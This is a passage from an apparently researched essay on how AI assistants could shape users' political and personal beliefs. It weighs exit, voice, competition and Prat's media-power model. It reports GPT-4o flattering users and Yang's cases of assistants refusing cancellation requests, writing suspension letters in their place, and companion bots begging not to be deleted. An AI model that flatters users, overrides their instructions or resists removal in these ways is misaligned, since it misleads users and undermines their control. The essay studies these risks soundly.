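- Short exposure. Three months is little compared with years of use. The evidence here is mixed: Stray and colleagues ran their experiment for six months and found no larger effect than Piccardi and colleagues found in ten days, although they tested different changes.
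- Low interest in politics. People may skim past political posts without taking them in. That would protect them from political messages but not from advice that they had asked for.
- Earlier shaping. If a feed has already changed its users, taking it away may reveal nothing, as the results from X suggest. Against this, Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects differed by how long people had been on Facebook. By 2020, though, many Americans had used it for years, so there may have been few real newcomers to compare.
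- Effects on society as a whole. An experiment compares people who live in the same society, so it misses anything that reaches both groups.

To state the last explanation more precisely, suppose that a new algorithm changes a person's opinion by *a* through their own feed, and by *b* because everyone else now has the algorithm too. The change *b* could come from friends whose views have changed or from politicians who have learned to write posts that the algorithm promotes. It could also be negative, for instance if opponents organize in response. Giving the algorithm to everyone changes opinions by *a* + *b*, but an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people estimates only *a* and can't determine the sign or size of *b*.

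Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to have larger effects if platforms adopt them, partly because creators would then have a reason to make their content less divisive. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that social media can easily violate the assumptions behind randomized trials, especially when researchers are studying change in a whole society. It recommends combining experiments with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do.

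These explanations are compatible, and most are probably true to some extent. The evidence for weak messages and low interest is fairly direct, since researchers have measured how little politics people see on Facebook and how much better a strong persuader does. The evidence that outside checks matter is mostly indirect. A person with many sources is plausibly harder to influence than a person with one, but none of these experiments varied the number of sources enough to find out, so they don't show that outside checks work.

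### An experiment that could separate them

To find out what a check contributes, researchers would need to give people the same exposure with and without the check. For the Texan's Senate race, they could recruit several thousand voters who agree to use a particular assistant for a few months. They would randomly assign half to a version that slants its answers and half to a neutral version. Within each half, some people would see a newspaper's comparison of the candidates every week, while the others would agree to get political news only from the assistant.

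Let *E* stand for the effect of the slant, which is the difference in opinion between people with the slanted assistant and people with the neutral one. The experiment gives two values of it:

*contribution of the check = E(without newspaper) − E(with newspaper)*

Suppose that the slant moves people by 6 points without the newspaper and by 1 point with it. The newspaper then reduces the effect by 5 points, so losing it would matter a great deal. If instead the slant moves people by 1 point with or without the newspaper, something else is keeping the effect small, such as settled opinions or weak messages, and losing the newspaper would matter little. An experiment that only included people with the newspaper would find a 1-point effect either way. Existing experiments on feeds have roughly this limitation, because their participants kept whatever outside checks they had.

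The same design could test other checks. Researchers could have some participants discuss the race with a friend each week, or give some an easy way to ask a rival assistant the same question. Varying the strength of the slant and the length of the study would help test two more of the explanations. Recruiting people who had never used an assistant would help test whether earlier use had already shaped people's views. Effects on society are harder to test because researchers would have to assign whole towns or circles of friends, rather than individuals, to one version of the assistant.

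One good reason nobody has done this is that measuring the difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as measuring a single effect of the same size. Nyhan and colleagues had 23,377 participants and could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations. A similar study would need more than 90,000 participants to detect a contribution that small from a check.

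The other reason is ethical. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content because increasing it might have harmed participants, and cutting people off from correction while an assistant misleads them would be much worse. A safer experiment would recruit people who already rely heavily on an assistant and have few other sources, and add an outside check for half of them. If the assistant then had less influence on that half, that would be direct evidence that the check works. Researchers could also keep the slant mild, use a low-stakes topic, and tell all participants the truth at the end, but a mild slant on a minor topic would produce smaller effects and so require even more participants.

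## Leaving or switching assistants

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a service gets worse. Exit means they stop using the service or move some or all of their use to a rival. Voice means they stay and complain or protest to get the service changed. The provider loses customers through exit and learns what they dislike through voice.

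For exit to limit shaping, five things have to be true:

1. The user notices the shaping, or at least some sign of it.
2. The user minds.
3. A rival exists that differs in the respect that matters.
4. The user can afford to switch, counting time and lost convenience as well as money.
5. The provider feels the loss enough to change.

The Texan choosing a Senate candidate might not meet the first condition. The answer's lean was too slight for anyone to detect without seeing what other voters got. It also favored the Texan's own party, so they might not mind if they found out. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave potentially disempowering conversations more thumbs-up ratings than usual, which suggests that this problem is common.

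Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality often leave first. This problem could be worse for systems optimized on user feedback. Suppose 100 people use and rate an assistant, and 70 of them like its flattery. If 20 of the 30 critics leave, approval rises from 70% to 87.5% (70 of 80), although the assistant has not changed. A provider that watches ratings more closely than departures would have more reason to keep the flattery.

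### How far a provider can move its users

Prices and market shares are poor measures of power over users, especially when a service is free. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed measuring instead how far a firm can change its users by changing its algorithm. They define performative power as

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where

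- U is the set of users, |U| is how many there are, and u is any one of them;
- F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as different versions of its algorithm, and f is one of those actions;
- z(u) is some fact about user u as things stand, such as their opinion of a candidate, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f;
- dist is a measure of the distance between the two;
- E takes the average over chance, since people do not respond in a fully predictable way;
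- Σ adds up the results for all users, and dividing by |U| gives the average per user;
- sup, short for supremum, picks out the action with the largest average effect.

Suppose a new version of an assistant would raise one voter's rating of a candidate by 3 points, lower another's by 3 and leave a third's unchanged. The average rating would stay the same, but the average size of the change would be 2 points, so P is at least 2. P therefore captures the effect of an assistant that pushes each user toward their own party, which a poll of average opinion could miss.

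Hardt and colleagues then worked out what affects P in a simple market, in which people change something about themselves to get a favorable decision from an algorithm. Video makers, for example, change their videos to get recommended. Let γ be the value of being recommended and β the value of the best outside option, such as posting elsewhere. The surplus, Δγ, is γ − β, or zero if the outside option is better. If a recommendation is worth 10 and the outside option 7, a video maker will spend at most 3 on satisfying the algorithm. This leads to a limit on the firm's power:

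P ≤ 2LΔγ

L is the largest change, measured by dist, that a person can make per unit of cost. The limit on P includes a factor of 2 because the current algorithm may already have moved someone by up to Δγ in one direction, and a new one could move them by up to Δγ in another. Better outside options raise β, which shrinks the surplus and lowers the limit on P, so a monopoly has more power when its users' alternatives are poor.

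Personalization increases a firm's power because a single rule changes the behavior only of people who fall just short of it. Those who already meet it, or would find it too burdensome to meet, stay as they are. A firm that sets a separate rule for each person can demand as much change from each as that person will tolerate.

Competition has the opposite effect. If two firms offer the same service and everyone picks whichever demands less of them, each firm gains by demanding slightly less than the other, until neither can go lower without losing money. At that point P is zero for both, and a firm that demands more loses its users to the rival. In a related model, firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly.

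This is probably the best theoretical support for relying on exit, but it assumes that people know what the firm is demanding and feel the burden of it. Someone whose opinion an assistant has shifted without their noticing feels almost no burden. L can then be extremely large, so the limit on P restricts little. Users can also change even when each firm has zero power. If two video platforms both reward ten-minute videos, people will make ten-minute videos, although neither platform could change that alone. Similarly, switching would do little for users if every assistant flattered them.

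Competition could reduce a firm's incentive to steer its users as well as its ability to do so. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning what people already like from steering them toward behavior that suits the firm better. A firm with little performative power gains little from steering.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a version of this power for web search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly chose, for each search, whether and how to rearrange the results. It recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Where ads or shopping boxes also appeared, the reduction reached 66%.

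The order of search results influenced what these users clicked, even though rival search engines were easily available, so stable preferences alone did not determine their choices. But the experiment measured only clicks, and a click is a much smaller effect than a lasting change in belief. One of the researchers worked for Italy's competition authority, which might incline them toward finding market power, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss on that ground.

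### Inertia and preference in web search

Google has long argued that competition is only a click away. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested how readily people would make that click. They recruited 2,354 desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google, and randomly assigned them to a control group or one of three treatments:

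- The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing.
- They offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks and then let them choose freely. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched, and a third of those who switched kept Bing afterwards.
- They paid a third group $10 to change their default for two days and then gave no further instructions. Of the Google users who did so, 46% were still using Bing two months later.

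Many Google users seem to have preferred Google because they didn't know Bing. Roughly 19% of those offered $10 chose Bing after trying it, compared with 1.2% of those who chose without a trial. Most who tried Bing still went back to Google, so many people also prefer Google after trying both.

Many users whose default was changed to Bing stayed with it out of inertia. Among those who kept Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or had not bothered. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the direct cost of switching is negligible but that about a third of users persistently ignore the choice. In their model, removing every obstacle, including mistaken beliefs about quality, would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%, leaving Google with a large majority.

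In another part of the experiment, the browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people paid to try it. They noticed and rated Bing's quality lower, but the researchers found no statistically significant fall in its use. The estimated fall was 3.4 percentage points, and the researchers could not rule out a fall of up to 9 points. People may thus keep using a service that has become noticeably worse, and a slight political slant would be much harder to notice than reversed search results.

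Microsoft supplied Bing data for the study, three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had done litigation consulting for Google. Universities and the Sloan Foundation funded the work. The participants were better educated and richer than US adults in general, and the experiment did not cover phones, where switching may be harder.

The main lesson for assistants is that few people will switch when offered a list of alternatives they haven't tried. According to the model, asking people to choose a search engine when they first install Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default for a while and then asking them to choose would cut Google's share by 15 points, with almost no average loss to users.

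### What makes an assistant hard to leave

Search engines work reasonably well without knowing their users, but an assistant often gets better as it learns about its user. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers will lose out if generative AI becomes another duopoly*, compares this to executives who keep the same human assistant for decades because that person knows their habits, favorite restaurants and partner's birthday. Buttle argues that Google and OpenAI added memory and access to search history partly to make it harder for users to leave. Links to email, calendars and private messages would make leaving harder still. Buttle was writing on behalf of news publishers, who want many AI companies competing to license their articles, but the incentive is still plausible.

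Phones provide a precedent. The UK competition regulator found that, among recent phone buyers, 8% of iPhone users had switched from Android and 5% of Android users had switched from an iPhone. Low switching alone is weak evidence of lock-in, since satisfied users also stay. It is similarly hard to tell why people stay with an assistant, because its memory makes the service both better and harder to leave. Memory also makes personalization easier, which increases a firm's power in the model by Hardt and colleagues.

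Buttle's remedy is data portability, which would let users take their personal data to a rival, much as they can keep a phone number when they change networks. Facts such as a food allergy should transfer easily. An assistant's tacit knowledge of how someone thinks may not, and in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect this knowledge to create stronger lock-in than existing platforms have. If the answers the Texan gets lean because the assistant's memory includes their politics, importing that memory into a rival might also make the rival's answers lean.

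An assistant can also obstruct a user's decision to change course. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected reports of assistants that used past conversations as grounds to question or refuse a request, and of companion systems that begged users not to delete them. Yang searched for such cases, so the reports don't show how common they are. In an experiment with 360 people, the assistant sometimes wrote a suspension letter when told to cancel, and 75% of the people who received this version sent it. Only 11 of them still said at the end that they wanted to cancel, so many of the others may have accepted the change. When the assistant refused outright, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they did send matched the instruction.

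Defaults favor assistants built into apps people already use. Meta put its assistant in WhatsApp's search bar, and ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* reports that users could not remove it. People who never chose their assistant may not think about leaving it.

### Signs of competition

The market nevertheless looks much less settled than web search. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) reports that ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 86% in the year to March 2025 to about 65% in January 2026. Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to figures from Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). ICLE argues that AI models have weaker network effects than social media because a user gains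 little when other people join. It also argues that new firms keep attracting money and customers.

ICLE has an interest in this conclusion. Truth on the Market, a blog its staff write for, lists Amazon, Facebook and Google among the center's current or past funders. Some of the white paper's evidence is also weaker than it looks. It says Meta's assistant had less than 1% of the market in January 2026 despite its place in WhatsApp, which would suggest that defaults matter little, but this figure is a share of chatbot traffic and probably misses much of the use inside Meta's own apps. The assistant was already reaching more than 700 million users in 2025, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*.

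The figures for ChatGPT and Gemini are evidence that rivals can grow quickly, but they don't show that anyone left ChatGPT. Its share can fall while its audience grows, as long as other services grow faster. Google also controls Android and Chrome, so some of Gemini's growth may come from defaults. And people who do switch may want better code or a lower price, in which case the provider learns nothing from losing them about whether its assistant was distorting anyone's beliefs.

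Competition could even make shaping worse. The Institute for New Economic Thinking article describes "toxic competition", in which rivals compete to profile and influence people because that is how they earn money. The institute began with funding from the investor George Soros and is often critical of free markets, so it may lean in the opposite direction from ICLE. The article's main example is advertising. According to the UK competition authority, firms that give up ads based on people's behavior earn around 70% less when their competitors keep using them. The argument applies less directly to assistants funded by subscriptions, although they could still win customers through flattery, which experiments suggest many users prefer.

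Using several assistants makes exit easier. People who already use a second assistant know how it behaves, as most Google users did not with Bing, and they can switch gradually. Many people probably use both ChatGPT and Gemini, given the size of their audiences, but the audience totals don't show how people divide their use. Someone who asks one assistant about spreadsheets and the other about quarrels with their sister gets no second opinion on either subject. Even asking both the same question provides a second opinion only if the answers differ.

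### GPT-4o and the value of voice

User complaints appeared to work well in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. People complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The problem was obvious, and the people who complained wanted the flattery to stop.

Four months later, many users wanted the opposite of what those critics had asked for. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. The company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI (2026) later wrote that some of them preferred its conversational style and warmth. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that in September a company executive said ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of sensitive or emotional conversations. Even users who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore end up talking to a different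 model.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates demand if it covers all users, since the company had restored the model only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it and that several wrongful-death lawsuits named it. Some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). Switching to a rival company would not have helped them, because no rival could offer GPT-4o.

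*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment that the newer models were less capable. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to resist its removal. In that case, the AI's influence on its users has produced some of the protest that should have limited that influence.

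The posts themselves are more mixed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of them. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. Most fit none of the study's categories. Some users had spent a long time building their workflows on GPT-4o and lost them without notice. Others objected on principle to a company choosing the model for them. Both complaints are reasonable whether or not the user was fond of the model. Protest posts are also weak evidence about the much larger number of users who did not join the protest.

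A user's attachment to a model makes their complaint poor evidence that the model was good for them. The complaint is not worthless, since people also protest when a favorite pub closes and nobody thinks they have been manipulated. A better test is whether someone outside the relationship can check the reason given. A business can show that a change broke its workflow. If a user posts that GPT-4o understood them better than anyone else, a friend or therapist might be able to tell whether it was helping, but OpenAI could not tell from the post. The company should not decide alone which complaints are symptoms of attachment, because it could then dismiss any unwelcome criticism.

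OpenAI responded to both groups, removing the flattery when critics complained and restoring the older model when its admirers did. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and enthusiasm. Complaints clearly influence this provider, but the direction depends on who complains. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that it may no longer be possible to control such systems once attachment to them is widespread. This is a reason to test how a model affects people before millions of them become attached to it.

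### Assistants that answer to their users

If the main problem is that providers control assistants, one solution is to give that control to users. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish "platform agents", which serve the company that runs them, from "agent advocates", which act only for the user. An agent advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could combine feeds from several social networks, look for better deals elsewhere, and detect attempts to track the user. Its memory would stay with the user, so leaving a shop or a social network would no longer mean starting again.

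Kapoor and colleagues think that this would require public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own, shared technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking outside agents. Amazon has already sued the AI company Perplexity over access, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' accounts and disguised itself as a human visitor. Amazon may have legitimate security concerns, but it also benefits if customers have to shop through its own pages.

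The proposal has serious difficulties, many of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI agent is loyal to its user. A company selling agent advocates would face the same temptations as the platforms and might later stop serving its users' interests. Earlier attempts to decentralize the internet mostly failed, and hundreds of millions of people use the big companies' chatbots even though alternatives exist. Capable models may also remain too demanding to run on home computers for some time, which would leave many users dependent on someone else's servers.

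Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents could succeed where earlier projects failed, because one agent can work across many services and the user does not have to persuade friends to move. That would make switching easier. It would do less to help users notice an assistant's influence or mind it, since a loyal agent that gives its user what they ask for might still flatter them. The user would also depend on one agent for information from every service, so any bias in its underlying model would affect all that information.

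## Competing sources when one assistant selects them

An agent that gathered news from every service would also choose which sources its user heard. Competing sources are probably the most familiar defense against media power, because a slanted answer does less harm to someone who also hears the other side. This defense depends on opposing messages offsetting each other, which they do only under certain conditions.

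### Why opposing messages cancel

The political scientist John Zaller gave an influential account of this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people do not have a finished opinion on every issue. They have a store of considerations, or reasons to favor or oppose something, and when asked for an opinion they answer from whichever considerations come to mind. A message adds to the store if people receive it and do not reject it, and they tend to reject messages they can tell conflict with their values. If someone has F considerations in favor of a candidate and A against, the chance of a favorable answer is roughly F/(F + A).

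Suppose the Texan choosing a Senate candidate has five considerations for one candidate and five against, so the chance of supporting that candidate is 50%. Two favorable points from an assistant raise it to 7/12, or 58%. Two unfavorable points from a newspaper bring it back to 7/14, or 50%. The newspaper has to reach the same person for this to happen, but it doesn't have to rebut the assistant or even discuss the same subject. Zaller later argued that media effects look small in elections partly because large opposing effects mostly cancel out.

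Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested whether opposing arguments cancel out in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They gave adults and college students arguments about a plan to limit urban growth or about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They varied which arguments people read, how strong the arguments were and how often they appeared. A strong argument moved opinion when people read it alone, but people who read strong arguments from both sides ended up with opinions close to those of people who had read none. Weak arguments did not offset strong ones, even when repeated.

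In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman presented the two sides' arguments days or weeks apart. Most people followed whichever argument they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

Both results matter for assistants. An assistant could present both sides and still keep them from cancelling out by giving one side's best argument and the other side's weakest. Someone who consults an assistant many times a day will usually have heard from it more recently than from a newspaper.

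Competing sources limit an assistant's influence only if other sources exist, people use them, and they are independent of the assistant and of each other. Someone who follows five websites that all rewrite the same news agency report has, in effect, one source.

### When rival sources are missing or unused

Russia's 1999 parliamentary election shows how much a single rival source can matter. About three quarters of Russians could receive NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared results in places with and without NTV's signal, after adjusting for other differences between them. Where people could watch NTV, the government party's vote share was 8.9 percentage points lower and the main opposition parties' combined share was 6.3 points higher.

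NTV favored an opposition party, so the study measures the effect of a rival slant rather than of accurate reporting. Zaller's kind of cancellation requires only a rival slant. By contrast, a study of US newspapers from 1869 to 2004 found that the opening or closing of a partisan paper had no detectable effect on how the parties fared. One plausible reason for the difference is that American readers usually had other papers to turn to. Another is that Russian parties in 1999 were new and had few loyal voters.

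Fox News influenced votes even though its viewers had plenty of alternatives. People watch a channel more when it has a low number in the cable lineup, and channel numbers vary between places for reasons that have little to do with politics. *Bias in Cable News* (Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu, 2017) used this variation to estimate Fox's effect. Among people who watched Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week because of its favorable position, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. The paper's model implies that without Fox, the Republican presidential vote would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The 2008 figure depends heavily on the model, because there was no election without Fox News that year to compare it with.

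Access to competing sources may not be enough to get people to use them. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information. Chen and Yang also encouraged some of them to read foreign news for a limited period, with rewards for answering questions about it. These students kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, political attitudes and intended behavior changed substantially.

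The students had not known what they were missing, like the Google users who kept Bing only after being paid to try it. But the students changed once they used the other sources, so competing sources worked as a check when people used them. Outside a study, nobody will pay users to look elsewhere, and an assistant that answers every question well enough gives them few other reasons to do so.

### Prat's index of media power

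The economist Andrea Prat devised a measure that accounts for how many sources each voter uses. Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, defines an owner's power as the ability to get voters to elect a candidate they would have rejected if reporting were unbiased. The calculation starts with individual voters:

1. Divide each voter's attention among the sources they follow. Someone with four sources gives each 25%, and someone with one source gives it 100%.
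2. Average these figures over all voters to get each source's attention share, *a*.
3. Assume the worst about the owner, who wants candidate A to win and does not care about profit or reputation.
4. Find the largest lead that this owner could take away from the better candidate, B.

The averaging matters because audience size may not show how much people depend on a source. *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat's 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes an imaginary country with two television channels, each watched by half the population. The first channel's viewers follow nothing else, while the second channel's viewers also use newspapers or websites. The channels would have equal ratings, but the first has an attention share of 50% and the second has 18.75%.

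The bound in step 4 takes a little algebra. Let σ be the fraction of honest news items that favor B, so that B deserves to win when σ is above one half. The owner does not invent anything but leaves out every item that favors B. Voters do not notice the omissions and do not switch to another source. If each voter remembers one item and votes accordingly, the share voting for A is

a + (1 − a)(1 − σ)

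A can still win as long as this is at least one half, which means that σ can be as high as 1/(2(1 − a)). Prat converts this into a lead, 2σ − 1, and the owner's maximum power is therefore

Π = a/(1 − a)

or 1 if *a* is one half or more. An owner with a 10% attention share could overturn a lead of 11 points, and an owner with 50% could decide any election.

These large numbers depend on naive voters, who take biased reporting at face value. Sophisticated voters know about the bias and disregard the biased reports. If a fraction *n* of voters are naive, *na* replaces *a*, and the bound becomes na/(1 − na). Following the news closely does not protect a naive voter. A naive voter who remembered everything from four sources, one of them biased, would still see mostly pro-A items until σ passed two thirds, because they would count the biased source's items like any other.

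Using survey data from 2012, Prat found that if all voters were naive, News Corp, which owned Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, could have overturned a 22-point lead. That would have been enough to decide almost any US presidential election. Comcast could have overturned a 15-point lead, and Time Warner a 12-point lead. The New York Times ranked tenth, behind Yahoo News.

These are upper limits, so Prat used a measured effect to make a more realistic estimate. An earlier study found that Fox's arrival on local cable systems raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in 2000. Given Fox's attention share of 16.3%, the higher figure implies that about 8.5% of voters are naive. News Corp would then have had roughly a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election.

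The estimate that 8.5% of voters are naive depends heavily on which study's effect is used. Prat also tried the larger effect in a 2014 draft of Martin and Yurukoglu's paper. By the formula above, that effect makes about half of voters naive, though Prat's draft says over 80%, which does not follow from its other numbers. The published version has about half as large an effect per minute, which would put the share near a quarter. The newspaper studies imply a share close to zero. The share of naive voters, the most important number in the calculation, could therefore be almost anywhere from zero to a half, and it may well differ between television, newspapers and assistants.

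### Four sources and one assistant

Suppose the Texan gives a quarter of their attention each to a newspaper, a television channel, a radio program and a news website. If all voters did the same and were naive, the owner of any one of these sources could overturn a lead of 0.25/0.75, or 33 points.

Suppose an assistant reads all four and gives the Texan a summary each morning. If the Texan reads nothing else, the assistant's attention share is better counted as 100% than as 0%. It reports nothing of its own, but every item passes through it, and an owner's power in the model comes entirely from leaving things out, which is most of what summarizing involves. Prat similarly argues that a news aggregator with complete freedom to adjust its algorithm could affect what voters learn as much as any other source.

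The answer is 0% if the Texan would see all the same items anyway. Between these extremes, a reasonable measure of the assistant's share is the fraction of the Texan's news that arrives only through it. If the Texan still reads the newspaper every morning but leaves the other three sources to the assistant, its share is 75%. Following links in the summary lowers this share less than it might seem, because a click can reveal that the summary distorted an article, but the summary doesn't link to articles the assistant left out.

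The table applies Prat's formula to an electorate in which everyone is in the Texan's position and uses the same assistant. Each entry is the largest lead, in percentage points, that the assistant's provider could overturn.

| Share of news arriving only through the assistant | 8.5% of voters naive | 25% naive | 50% naive | All naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 7 | 14 | 33 |
| 50% | 4 | 14 | 33 | 100 |
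| 75% | 7 | 23 | 60 | 100 |
| 100% | 9 | 33 | 100 | 100 |

If an assistant goes from being one of four sources to being the only route to all four, the bound on its influence rises about fourfold when few voters are naive, and by more when many are. Even if only 8.5% of voters are naive, the bound is nine points, which is larger than the winning margin in many presidential elections.

The four original sources keep their influence when an assistant selects from them. If the television channel ignores a story, the assistant has no report from the channel to pass on. Separate sources divide control over what a voter hears, but an assistant that selects from them adds a second point at which something can be left out, so the shares of control add up to more than 100%. A regulator who counted the assistant as a fifth source with a 20% share would badly underestimate its influence.

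Actual conditions are far from the bottom row. On the generous estimate given earlier, chatbots together had an average attention share of about 2.7% for news in the United States. Assuming all the chatbots lean the same way, that share gives a bound of 2.8 points if every voter is naive and 0.2 points if 8.5% are. AI summaries in search would add an unknown amount to this.

Two of the model's assumptions may also be too pessimistic for assistants. The first is that voters never switch sources, but a minority of Italian viewers changed channels when Silvio Berlusconi was in power and state television's coverage shifted. The second is that the owner can leave things out in secret. Researchers can put the same question to an assistant thousands of times and compare its answers with the sources, although personalization makes this harder because each user may get a different answer. Prat notes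 that media power would be lower if voters could see how many items a source reported, because they could then work out that it was biased. An assistant could disclose more than that, for instance by stating that its summary draws on 6 of the 31 reports it found.

### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center analyzed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. Lieb reports that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits. But Google does not show summaries at random. They may appear more often for simple questions, which people would have settled without a click anyway.

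A randomized experiment has since removed that doubt. Agarwal and Sen (2026, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*) recruited 1,065 US Chrome users to install a browser extension for two weeks. For some users, the extension hid Google's AI summaries and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when they saw it, a fall of 38%. Searches that ended without a click were a third more common with the summary. On searches without a summary, the two groups clicked equally often, as one would expect if the summaries caused the difference.

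Hiding the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with their searches or how easily they felt they found information. Agarwal and Sen infer from this that the summaries divert traffic from publishers without much benefit to users. It also suggests that users do not miss the sources they no longer open. In a third group, the extension sent every search to Google's conversational AI Mode. Those who kept using it visited publishers even less, but many dropped out or bypassed it, so the result is only suggestive. Such strong resistance is mildly encouraging because it shows that these people were still exercising a choice.

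A 38% fall still leaves 62% of the clicks. Most of the lost clicks were probably for facts such as opening hours or an actor's age, where nobody needed a second source. The experiment did not measure whether people ended up with less accurate beliefs.

Users of separate chatbots say they check sources fairly often. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means for journalism* (2026) reports a survey of people in 27 markets. Among those who used chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, according to the GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Among all respondents, the figure was 4% for chatbots, 19% for search engines and 17% for social media, but only 9% used chatbots for news.

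People's reports of their own clicking are less reliable than browser records, and some will have given the answer that sounds responsible. Still, these users seem more inclined to check than most. Those who clicked through from a chatbot were more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. People who followed the news most intensively were also more than twice as likely to use chatbots for it as those who got news once a day. So far, chatbots are mostly an additional news source for people who already have many. The Knight essay found that older people, people on low incomes and people who had not been to college tended to use fewer sources, so an assistant would have a larger attention share among them if they took it up.

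### Second opinions from other assistants

A person who does not want to read four newspapers might ask two assistants instead. Whether that helps depends on how independent the assistants are. Prat's model treats sources that lean in the same direction as if they had one owner and adds up their shares. Sources that lean in opposite directions do less damage together than either would alone.

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), Kai-Cheng Yang examined more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems, about 9% of which were to news outlets. The companies' systems favored different outlets, but each company's news citations were concentrated on a small number of them. The cited outlets leaned liberal overall, and few had low credibility. A conservative reader might reasonably see a shared slant in these results, a media researcher might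 see competent filtering, and both could be right. Citation counts don't show how an assistant used the articles.

The models' mistakes overlap more than their citations do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match only a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this also holds for current models and for questions about politics or health, agreement between two good assistants is weaker confirmation than it appears. A second assistant would still catch many mistakes, including any slant that only one provider had introduced.

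The same material can also reach a person in several formats and seem like several sources. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, had 483 people read a page of search results on a controversial topic and listen to an AI-generated podcast based on the same results. For some participants, the researchers slanted both toward one side. Attitudes changed more when people heard the podcast first. The podcast had no other material, so it could not correct the search results, but a survey of media habits would have counted the two as separate sources.

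### Assistants as a corrective source

An assistant can also correct other sources, and the best evidence for this comes from people who believe conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against the theory, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

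That is unusually durable compared with the effects in the political persuasion experiments described earlier. Participants could have read rebuttals of their theories at any time, just as the Beijing students could have read foreign news once they had the tools. A rebuttal written for everyone may not address the particular photograph or document that convinced one person, but an assistant can, and this can turn an available source into one that people use.

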